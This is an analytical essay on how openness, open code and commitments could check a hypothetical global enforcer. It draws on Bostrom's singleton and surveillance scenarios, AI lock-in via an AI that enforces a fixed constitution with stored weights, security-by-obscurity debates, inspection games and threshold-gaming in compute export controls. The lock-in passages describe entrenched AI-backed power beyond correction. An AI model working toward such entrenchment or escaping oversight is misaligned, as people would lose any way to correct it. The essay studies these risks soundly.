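# Transparency, open code and verifiable commitments as checks on a global enforcer

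## What a global enforcer is and what outsiders would need to see

A global enforcer is a single body that can impose rules everywhere, with no equal or higher authority. No such body exists. The idea comes up in debates about technologies so destructive that one hostile or careless group could do catastrophic harm, so a ban that holds in most countries may be little better than no ban. An enforcer strong enough to impose the ban everywhere could also do a great deal of damage, and people outside it would want some way of noticing if it did.

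Openness is one commonly suggested check on a global enforcer. The enforcer could publish its rules, the source code of its software or a log of its decisions. If it has to keep a record secret, it could publish a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the record now and lets others check it later. How much this helps depends on what kind of body the enforcer is, which abuses people fear, and what outsiders would need to be able to do with the published material.

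### Singletons and narrow mandates

The usual term for a world with one supreme authority is "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A singleton could also contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

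Enforcing one ban takes much less than this. A narrow mandate allows the enforcer to act only against a short list of dangers. Bostrom described something similar, a machine singleton that would act merely as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" and would be almost undetectable in daily life.

Bostrom made the case for building such an enforcer in a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He considered what would happen if some future invention made mass destruction easy, and concluded that civilisation could protect itself against the whole range of such inventions only with far stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now. His argument supports a fairly specific capacity to suppress activities that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and to resolve disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It does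 not call for the power to make states cooperate on everything else.

### The High-tech Panopticon

An enforcer with a narrow mandate may still have broad powers to watch people and intervene, as the "High-tech Panopticon" scenario in the same paper shows. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If the software flags something suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a freedom officer watches, listens and decides what to do. The officer can question the wearer over an audio link, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who persist after repeated warnings may face arrest. Nobody may take the tag off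 except in places that have adequate sensors. Bostrom estimated that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, continuously monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

All of this is meant to guard against a short list of dangers. The scenario has one sentence on abuse by the officers themselves, to the effect that AI mechanisms and human oversight closely monitor everything they do. It doesn't specify who employs the overseers or what an ordinary tag-wearer could check.

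Bostrom wrote that he would say "almost nothing" about the downsides of a global enforcer because people already knew them well, and added that his silence did not mean the objections were weak. Near the end of the paper, he warns that a world government that fell to a pernicious ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, and that even a surveillance system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism". His suggested safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent stakeholders must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker receives only the information she legitimately needs. He thought there might be no fundamental barrier to building a system that does its official job well and somewhat resists other uses, but he left open how likely anyone is to manage it. The safeguard would help the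 stakeholders, but anyone whose permission isn't required would still have to trust that the system works as described.

### Constitutions that AI enforces

Undetected abuse is worse if it can last. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make extremely durable institutions feasible. One of their examples is an institution that maintains a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They think such an institution could pursue its goal for millions of years if it had uncontested military and economic dominance.

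Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates the proposal as four steps for a dominant power that wants to fix a constitution indefinitely:

1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AI the means of enforcement, for instance by building all military and police machines to obey the constitution.
3. Store copies of its weights (the numbers that training sets inside an AI model and that determine its outputs) in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
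4. Reload the original from time to time and use it to check whether the working systems have drifted away from their goal.

The last step would be like a supreme court that could call up the constitution's drafters and ask them what they meant.

These claims are about feasibility, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to try this. They call their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but are less certain that engineers could give an AI system the intended values and keep those values from shifting. They also note that an institution could block all change except from a few chosen sources, such as democratic voting.

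Openness matters because such an institution might leave few chances to correct mistakes. Past regimes have ended because foreigners invaded, leaders aged and died, or soldiers and officials stopped obeying. An enforcer with loyal AI systems instead of human staff and no foreign rivals would avoid most of those risks. If outsiders overlooked a bad clause in its constitution at the start, they might never get another chance to remove it.

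### The training-run authority

Suppose a training-run authority bans unlicensed AI training runs above a published compute limit of 10^27 arithmetic operations and can shut down data centres in any country. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's weights. The authority makes 10,000 decisions a year to grant or refuse licences, order inspections and close sites. Some of these decisions rest on secret intelligence, such as a report from an informant inside a company. The figures are arbitrary.

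The limit is high. Finnveden and colleagues cite 2022 prices at which about $10 an hour rented a set of eight AI chips capable of 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second. One such set would need between 3,000 and 30,000 years to reach 10^27 operations, and renting it for that long would cost roughly $280 million to $2.8 billion. Hobbyists and university departments would never come near the limit, so the mandate is narrow, but enforcing it requires much broader powers. To know that nobody is over the limit, the authority has to know a good deal about what every large data centre in the world is computing. The power to switch off a data centre also extends to whatever else runs there, which may include the systems of a bank, a hospital or a newspaper that criticises the authority.

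Outsiders would want to be able to detect at least five abuses:

- **Changing the rules unannounced.** The published limit stays at 10^27 while inspectors quietly begin to act at 10^26, or adopt a way of counting operations that puts more runs over the line.
- **Sparing friends.** An ally's company trains far above the limit without a licence and the authority does nothing.
- **Targeting enemies on false grounds.** The authority closes a critic's data centre over an illegal run that never took place, and classifies the supposed evidence.
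- **Acting off the record.** An official telephones a power company, the data centre loses its electricity, and the event appears nowhere among the 10,000 decisions.
- **Widening the mandate.** The authority starts to treat publishing a research paper, or hosting a protest movement's website, as preparation for a prohibited run.

These abuses would leave very different traces. The owner of a data centre that the authority closed on false grounds knows that something is wrong and will complain, even if she cannot prove it. Favouritism produces no such complainant when it consists of failing to act, such as never inspecting an ally. A mandate can widen in small, individually defensible steps, and perhaps only someone who compared several years of decisions would see the direction. A complete and accurate log of decisions might well expose a widening mandate but contain nothing about the ally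 that inspectors never visited.

### Four links between a record and a remedy

Any form of publication works as a check only if a true and complete record of the enforcer's act exists, somebody outside the enforcer understands the record, and somebody can respond in a way that the enforcer cannot ignore.

All four conditions held in a small criminal case that the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes in his *Wired* essay *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). In 2005, New York police arrested a seventeen-year-old over a shooting in an elevator. The boy claimed that a detective had tried to talk him out of getting a lawyer. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned the boy, but the boy had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence put the recording and a transcript into evidence, the prosecution lowered its offer from fifteen years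 to seven, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

Schneier credits the recording with reducing the imbalance of power between suspect and detective. It did so only because the detective answered to prosecutors and a court he did not control. If he had been the highest authority in the city, the same recording would probably have made very little difference.

The four conditions combine like probabilities. The chance that an abuse leads to a remedy is

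P(remedy) = P(record exists) × P(true and complete) × P(understood) × P(effective response),

where each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. If the chance of an effective response is one in ten, then perfect logs and perfect readers raise the chance of a remedy to one in ten and no higher. The factors probably affect one another as well. People who expect no response have little reason to work through 10,000 decisions a year, and officials who expect none have little reason to fear an accurate record.

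### Why a missing rival weakens the response

Bostrom lists several ways in which other countries can put pressure on one that goes bad. Rivals may overtake it economically, invade it or otherwise intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and the sight of better-run societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these pressures would act on a bad singleton.

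The loss of an outside example also makes the record harder to understand. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they could see non-totalitarian societies that were obviously richer and happier. They would not have learned this from official documents. If the world has only one authority over training runs, nobody can compare its rate of mistaken shutdowns with another authority's and ask why it is, say, three times as high.

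A narrow mandate reduces the problem somewhat. The training-run authority would not collect taxes or allocate territory, and national governments, courts and newspapers would keep operating. Governments could in principle withhold money or staff. But a government that can paralyse the authority when it abuses its power can also do so when it is doing its job, and then the ban no longer holds everywhere. The independence that makes enforcement reliable also makes it difficult to respond to abuse, and no design seems able to remove this conflict completely.

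### Brin's case for watching the watchers

The best-known argument that openness can restrain powerful watchers is in *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the physicist and novelist David Brin. He called for "reciprocal transparency", meaning that if the authorities can see the citizens, the citizens must be able to see the authorities. In his first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police, and residents may even believe official statements that the cameras have gone when the authorities have only made them smaller. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the camera control room, to make sure that officers are looking for violent crime "and only crime", which acts as a check on a widening mandate. For a global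 enforcer, however, an open control room would also show evaders, the people who study its methods in order to escape it, where nobody is looking.

Brin assumes that surveillance is coming regardless of the law, and that privacy laws would leave the tools with the rich, the police and a technical elite. He also argues that people need the means to force criticism on their leaders, because criticism is the only known cure for error and leaders hate it more than most people do. If he had to choose between privacy and accountability, he would choose accountability because he thinks liberty depends on it, though he doesn't claim that candour is always better than secrecy.

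Schneier objected that mutual disclosure does little when power is unequal. A police officer who demands identification can use it to search databases and open a file on the person, who gains far less from learning the officer's name. He suggested that the more power people already have, the more they gain from new information. He thought openness in government was generally good and narrowed the gap in power, but he denied that it cancels out surveillance from above.

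Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy also benefits the powerful most, so Schneier's exponent is a reason for less secrecy. He added that free societies have long dealt with unequal power by dividing elites and setting them against each other, such as unions against management, regulators against moguls, and campaigning organisations against any centre of power. When police arrest people for recording them, judges throw the arrests out.

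This is a good answer for an ordinary democracy but a much weaker one for a world with a sole enforcer. Each of those examples includes a second power strong enough to act on what the public sees. Without that power, citizens can still watch, but nobody has to respond to what they see. Brin (2026) later made a similar point on his blog, writing that keeping the Enlightenment experiment going would take AI types diverse enough to hold each other accountable and prevent monoliths. A global enforcer is a monolith by design, at least within its own field.

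His argument could still apply if the founders built some rivalry into the enforcer. Bostrom allows for a singleton whose inhabitants or their elected representatives decide what it does, and Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution could make itself immune to revolution and still let the population change it by voting. For the training-run authority, this might mean a court that has its own budget and engineers and can reopen a data centre over the authority's objection. The owner of a wrongly closed site could then take her evidence to that court.

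## Which secrets make enforcement safer and which only hide its faults

A court with the power to reopen a data centre would still depend on what the training-run authority let it see. The authority would have good reasons to hide some things, such as which sites it will inspect next week, because evaders could use that information. But officials can give the same reasons for hiding their mistakes or the favours they have done. People who design ciphers and computer systems have argued for well over a century about which secrets protect a system. Their main answer is that a secret should be something its owner can replace after a leak.

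### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so only the key has to stay secret. In a simple cipher that moves every letter forward by the same number of places, the design is the shifting and the key is the number. A serious cipher has far too many possible keys for anyone to try them all. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the principle as "the enemy knows the system" (Hall, Mundahl and Park, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, 2025).

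The reasoning is mostly about how hard it is to recover from a leak. Thousands of operators use an army's cipher machines, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or bribe a clerk. To replace the design, the army would have to build new machines, deliver them and retrain everyone. A key is easier to replace because it is only a short string of symbols, and fewer people need to know it.

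Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in 1975 under the name "open design". They argued, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Friday Star Wars*, that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the design. They added that openness lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without weakening it, and lets a sceptical user convince himself that the system is adequate. The last benefit matters most here, because openness about a global enforcer is meant to serve sceptics.

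Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the plans for their system. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish the plans, but an official who claims that publication would wreck a system is admitting that the system is weaker than it should be.

### Secrecy as an extra hurdle

Few security researchers think that hiding a design is always useless. Steven Bellovin, quoted in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, sees nothing wrong with keeping a design secret once it is strong enough to survive exposure, because secrecy gives the enemy one more obstacle. British codebreakers attacking the German Enigma machine were held up because they didn't know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. But Bellovin warned against relying on such secrecy. Hall and colleagues also accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's job harder. They object to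 secrecy as the main protection because it gives a false sense of security and, in the long experience of security researchers, tends to make systems less robust.

Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes how obscurity hid flaws in the special processors that banks used to protect cash machine customers' PINs. Banks had used them for about 20 years, and hardly anyone outside the payment industry had looked at them closely. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. In 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reports of cash machine flaws that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses in a trial. They published their findings just before the hearing, and readers downloaded the report more than 110,000 times. On another occasion,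 his team gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame.

These companies couldn't silence their critics for long. If a global enforcer banned reports about flaws in its systems, researchers would have no other jurisdiction to publish in.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

In 2002 Anderson proved a more surprising result, that under standard assumptions about how testing improves software, open and closed systems are equally secure. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, so progress slows down. After a long period of testing, the chance that the next test causes a security failure is roughly

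E ≈ K/t,

where t is the amount of testing so far and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Now suppose that the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

If λ = 4, secrecy makes the defenders' 10,000 hours of testing only as effective as 2,500, so the failure rate rises to K/2,500. But secrecy also makes an hour of an attacker's time only a quarter as effective, which divides the rate by four and brings it back to K/10,000.

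The result holds if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, testers find them at random, and the owner fixes each one immediately. Anderson said that real systems depart from these conditions and that he had not shown open and closed systems to be equivalent in general. The theorem is useful because it directs attention to these departures.

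The training-run authority would depart from them in at least three ways. First, its staff could read the code even if nobody else could. Secrecy would therefore slow evaders but not the staff, and the failure rate would fall to K/(λt). Anderson thought this kind of advantage soon disappears for commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers do far more work than the insiders. An enforcer's detection software, however, has no customers to test it.

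But publication would also bring in outside reviewers. If they multiplied useful testing by m, the open system's failure rate would be K/(mt), so in this extension of Anderson's model openness is safer when m is greater than λ. With λ = 4 and 50 capable testers on the staff, the public would have to contribute the equivalent of more than 150 others. That seems achievable for a program that every AI company in the world has a stake in, but less so for an obscure component that only a few specialists understand.

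Second, the authority might not fix what the reviewers found. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them, even though it had competitors, which a global enforcer would lack.

The third departure favours evaders whatever the authority publishes. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one, while a defender who works for a million hours has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of having found that same bug. A detection system with many small gaps will therefore let some evaders through, and neither openness nor secrecy will do much to prevent it.

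### Swire's model of what attackers learn

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), the law professor Peter Swire imagines a pit covered with leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. It works well against the first trespasser, but if he survives, he'll step around it next time, and if he has a radio, so will his friends. Hidden defences lose their value as attackers try again, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they found. Computer attackers can do all of this with very little effort, and Swire cites a US military report of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its systems. The defender's best response is to keep filling in old pits and digging new ones in random places, so that every attack is like a first attack.

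An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes a draft in which Swire used a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, and argued that secrecy helps surveillance a great deal. He had already concluded in 2001 that better security is probably not a sufficient reason to publish a surveillance system's code. There might be other reasons, such as verifying that the system complies with the law.

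The published model asks how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the four cases that result:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

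Swire thought disclosure mainly helps attackers when the defenders can reliably identify each other and have a chain of command to put fixes in place. It helps defenders more when they are numerous, scattered and can't be told anything without the attackers also hearing it. By this test the training-run authority looks rather like a military, since its inspectors know each other and take orders. But Swire's matrix covers only security against attackers, and some people in this case need protection from the authority itself. They are numerous, scattered and outside the chain of command.

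Swire also expected organisations that face no market test, especially government agencies, to keep more secret than is good for security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes how he later separated the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. Attracting business is one reason a software company may publish a standard, but a sole enforcer has no such reason to be open.

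When Swire announced the 2004 paper on a mailing list for security researchers, he wrote that secrecy often helps security and often hurts it. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, disputed Swire's view that computer and physical security are not necessarily different, replying that people may not know they have been hacked, whereas they know when a chair has been stolen. This matters for the advice to replace a secret after a leak, because an evader could copy the inspection schedule without anyone noticing. The authority would have to replace its schedules regularly, without waiting for evidence of a leak.

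### Sorting the authority's secrets

The training-run authority might want to keep at least five kinds of secret, which differ a lot in how closely they resemble a key.

| Secret | Can the authority replace it after a leak? | What secrecy could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | No, since new rules change what people may do | Unannounced changes, a widening mandate |
| Detection methods | Slowly and at great expense | Methods that fail or that flag innocent sites |
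| Inspection schedules | Yes, with a new random draw | Friends whom inspectors never visit |
| Sensor locations | Yes, if the sensors are portable | Sensors trained on critics |
| Informants | No | Invented evidence |

The case for secrecy is weakest for rules. A company can't obey a limit it can't read, and secret limits would allow most of the abuses outsiders worry about. Publishing an exact limit helps evaders somewhat, since they can stay just below it, but that is a reason to choose the limit carefully.

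Whether to keep detection methods secret is a harder question. Suppose the authority has software that uses a data centre's electricity use and chip deliveries to estimate what it is computing. The software took years to develop, covers every large site in the world, and is roughly understood by thousands of employees. The authority should assume that evaders will understand it too. It could publish the general method and keep secret a small part that it can easily change, such as which records it will cross-check this month.

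A blind spot that nobody knows how to remove is a hard case. Swire acknowledged that if defenders have already patched everything they can, disclosing the remaining flaw helps only attackers. But outsiders can't tell whether engineers are unable to fix a flaw or officials have never bothered to. They would need someone with access to the secret to judge any claim that the flaw can't be fixed.

A concealed sensor is like Swire's camera at first, but it becomes less useful, more like his pit, once evaders have found it. Moving it makes it useful again, but equipment in a building's foundations may be impossible to move. The authority could reveal how many sensors it has in each region without revealing where they are. If a region with two large data centres had 400 sensors, journalists could then ask whether some were being used to monitor an opposition party there.

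### An inspection game

Schedules are the item on the list most like keys. A small game shows how much of a schedule the authority can safely publish. An evader can hide an illegal training run in data centre A, where it is worth 2 to him, or in a smaller data centre B, where it is worth 1. The authority has one patrol, and the evader gets 0 if the patrol is at the site he chooses.

Let p be the chance that the patrol is at A. The evader can expect 2(1 − p) from A and p from B. If the authority publishes p, he will choose whichever is larger:

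| Published chance of a patrol at A | Evader's gain at A | Evader's gain at B | His best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two gains are equal when p = 2/3, and no other value of p leaves an evader who knows p with a smaller best gain. The authority can therefore publish the odds as long as it hides each day's draw until the patrol arrives.

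A secret fixed patrol at A, the more valuable site, might do better than the published odds. An evader who doesn't know where the patrol is and goes to A gains 0. If the secret leaks, he goes to B and gains 1. If the probability of a leak is q, his expected gain is q, so secrecy is better only if q is less than 2/3.

The evader may also work out the secret for himself. The obvious place for a single patrol is the more valuable site, A, and an evader who realises this will go to B even without a leak. If he does so with probability r, his expected gain rises to q + (1 − q)r. The published odds hold it to 2/3 however well he reasons, so even with q as low as 0.3, secrecy does worse once r is above about 0.52. The authority could try to outwit him by putting the patrol at B, but if he anticipates that too, he goes to A and gets 2.

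They don't protect against a leak of the draw. An evader who knows where today's patrol is will go to the other site, which is worth 1 on two days out of three and 2 on the third, an average of 4/3. This is worse for the authority than a known fixed patrol at A, but each leak helps him for only one day, because the next day's draw is new. If he learns the draw on a fraction d of days, he averages (2/3)(1 + d). Randomisation is therefore still better than a known fixed patrol as long as d is less than a half, but an employee who told him the draw every morning would defeat the system.

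A penalty strengthens the case for publishing the odds. Suppose an evader whom the patrol catches loses c instead of getting 0. The best odds for A become (2 + c)/(3 + 2c), and the evader's expected gain becomes (2 − c²)/(3 + 2c), which is negative when c is greater than about 1.41. An evader who believes the published odds then does better by staying at home. One who has never heard of the patrol may still make an attempt, and the authority then has to catch him.

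### The patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a more elaborate version of this game in August 2007. As Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the airport had too few officers to watch every road and terminal all the time, and attackers could observe a regular timetable and plan around it. The researchers' software, ARMOR, chose where to place vehicle checkpoints and, from November 2007, which terminals the dog patrols would visit. It accounted for the value of each target and several types of attacker, calculated the best probabilities for each option, and used them to draw the schedules at random. Police officers could override the result.

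The mathematical model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other observes it before responding. The first player can benefit from being observed. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, she gets 2 if both players choose at the same time, but 3.5 if she commits beforehand to playing each of her two moves with equal probability, because her opponent then has a reason to change his reply.

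Before ARMOR, the police had used one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so an observer could have predicted the next location. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) assessed the change in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. Two of the four evaluators had worked on ARMOR. In their model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams on a schedule that gave every option equal odds. Volunteers who played thieves in a laboratory game also did less damage against ARMOR's odds than against equal odds, whether or not they could observe the defence.

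There is much less evidence from the airport itself, and nobody can count the attacks that a patrol deters. In January 2009, seven stops at the checkpoints turned up firearms, which the evaluators called encouraging but not conclusive. A larger budget had also paid for more checkpoints, so the result can't be credited to randomisation alone.

The episode is better evidence that police can use this method openly. Television stations and national newspapers covered ARMOR, and Taylor and colleagues argued that public knowledge of it did not reduce its effectiveness, because the design assumes that attackers can watch the patrols and learn the odds.

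Published odds also let outsiders look for favouritism by comparing the odds with the actual visits, which they couldn't do if the odds were secret. Suppose the training-run authority announces that every licensed site has a 10 per cent chance of a random inspection each month, and publishes a list of its visits afterwards. The chance that a given site goes five years without a visit is 0.9^60, or about 0.18 per cent. One such site is weak evidence of favouritism, because roughly one in 500 sites would be missed by chance. But if an ally of the authority owns four sites and inspectors have visited none of them in five years, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in a hundred billion. Officials would also need to make a commitment in advance to show that they didn't redraw until they got a result they liked.

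### Informants

Some inspections will start with a tip from somebody inside a company, and the comparison with ciphers begins to fail in these cases. Swire retells the story of the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States during the First World War. British intelligence had decoded the telegram and wanted to tell the Americans without revealing that it could read German codes, so it went to great trouble to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. An authority protecting an informant would also be tempted to disguise its source. Its inspectors would need to give some other reason for their visit, and a false reason in the decision log would damage the record that outsiders rely on.

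Random inspections give informants some legitimate cover. Suppose a manager believes there is a 5 per cent chance that one of her employees has informed on the company this month. If inspectors came only after tips, a visit would prove that someone had informed. If they follow up every tip but also visit every site with a 10 per cent chance, a visit raises her suspicion only to about 34 per cent. The same secrecy equally protects an official who wants to harass a critic, since he can call the visit random or claim that there was a tip. The authority could limit this abuse by fixing and publishing the share of visits that follow tips, say one in five, without revealing which visits they were.

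If its secrets leak, the authority can draw a new inspection schedule in a second and move a portable sensor in a week, but it can't replace an informant. The informant may lose her job or her life, and other employees will hear what happened to her and keep quiet. Her name may remain dangerous for as long as she or her family can be found, whereas a schedule is harmless once the inspections are over. Even an authority that published everything it could replace would therefore make some decisions on evidence that the public can't examine.

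## Publishing exact limits and the conduct that gathers just below them

An exact published limit restrains the training-run authority because anyone can check its decisions against the limit. If the limit is 10^27 operations and the authority closes a data centre over a run of 9 × 10^26, the owner can point out that the run was below the limit. But evaders can also see how large a run is allowed to be. Some companies will keep their runs below the limit, as the law requires, while others will understate the size of a run or divide one large run into several that each look legal.

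### Cash deposits, tax returns and cars

American banks must report to the Treasury any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Some people split larger sums into deposits of, say, $9,000 to avoid a report, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime, even if the money is legal.

Taxpayers also bunch at thresholds. The economist Emmanuel Saez found that self-employed Americans cluster around the lowest income that qualifies for the largest earned income tax credit, but wage earners, whose employers report their pay separately, do not. This suggests that much of the bunching reflects what people report rather than what they earn. Car makers face taxes that change in steps with fuel economy, and far more of their models fall just on the favourable side of a rounding point than would by chance.

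Such a bulge is also useful evidence. If the authority published the reported size of every licensed run, a cluster at 9.9 × 10^26 would suggest that companies were trimming their runs or misreporting them. Journalists could then ask what the inspectors had done about it.

### Chips designed to fit the export limits

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia then produced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. It cut the link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Rhodium Group's *All In* notes that cut-down chips from Nvidia and Intel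 appeared within months of the controls. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports BIS's statement that its original limits had let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones.

In October 2023 BIS replaced the link speed test with a limit of 4,800 on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of smaller chips.

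Suppose a chip has a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres, so its density is 20. A designer could cut it into four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each, which is under the limit, but each would still have a density of 20. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the lighter of two tiers of control covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, and the stricter tier began at a density of 5.92. To escape the stricter tier, the designer would have to spread each small chip over more than 675 square millimetres. The four together would use over three times as much silicon as the original, which would make evasion much more expensive but still possible.

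Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023. It had fewer cores but fast memory, which suited it to running trained models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the H20 in 2025, then approved its sale that August on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

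Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. In November 2026 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that linked data centres count together.

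Designers could tell from the exact limits what to build next, and BIS took about a year to close the first gap. But because the limits were public, outsiders could see that a link speed of 400 was below the limit of 600 and argue that link speed was the wrong test. The H20 approval is harder to judge because no published test explains why a share of the proceeds should make an export acceptable. The Congressional Research Service records that some former officials objected to trading security decisions for revenue.

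### Compute thresholds in AI law

Several AI laws already use limits like the authority's. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

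American federal thresholds have been less stable. A 2023 presidential order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added export controls on the weights of some advanced models. The Commerce Department never enforced the framework and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

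The new limit of 12 million TPP measures capacity, not the size of a training run. It equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 16-bit operations, it allows 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, so a data centre at the limit would need about 42 years at full speed to reach the authority's 10^27 operations. Fifty such data centres working together would need about ten months, so it matters whether linked sites count as one.

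A fixed limit also becomes outdated. If better training methods each year halved the operations needed for a given ability, a model that once took 10^27 operations would take 1.25 × 10^26 three years later. The authority would have a good reason to lower its limit, and outsiders would have to distinguish a justified change from an attempt to widen its mandate. This would be easier if the authority published the evidence for each change before making it.

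### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyses how to set a rule when people will change their behaviour to satisfy it. It opens with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because this predicts success. Parents who know the rule can buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

In the model, the enforcer first publishes a test, and each person then pays for a disguise only if it costs less than she gains by passing. Suppose the enforcer measures training runs in units of 10^25 operations and sets the limit at 100. Passing is worth 10 to each company, and hiding each unit above the limit costs 1. A company with a run of 104 will pay 4 to make it look like 100. A company with a run of 112 would have to pay 12, so it won't disguise its run. All the runs between 100 and 110 will therefore appear to comply.

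The authority can catch them by moving the published limit to 90, since a company with a run above 100 would then have to pay more than 10 to get under it. But a company with a harmless run of 97 would also have to pay 7. If there is one company for each unit of size, the results are as follows.

| Published limit | Companies above 100 that pass | Companies below 100 that the limit excludes | Total cost for the excluded companies to pass |
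|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 | 112.5 |

A limit of 95 stops half the evaders for a quarter of the cost of stopping them all. Lowering the limit below 90 stops no more evaders, and at 85 the harmless companies above 95 would give up because passing would cost them more than it is worth.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this trade-off. They define the social burden as the average cost of passing for people who deserve to pass. For a broad class of costs, any limit that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary limit also raises the burden. The most accurate limit imposes the greatest burden of any limit worth considering, and Milli and colleagues think that institutions should often choose one between it and the ordinary limit.

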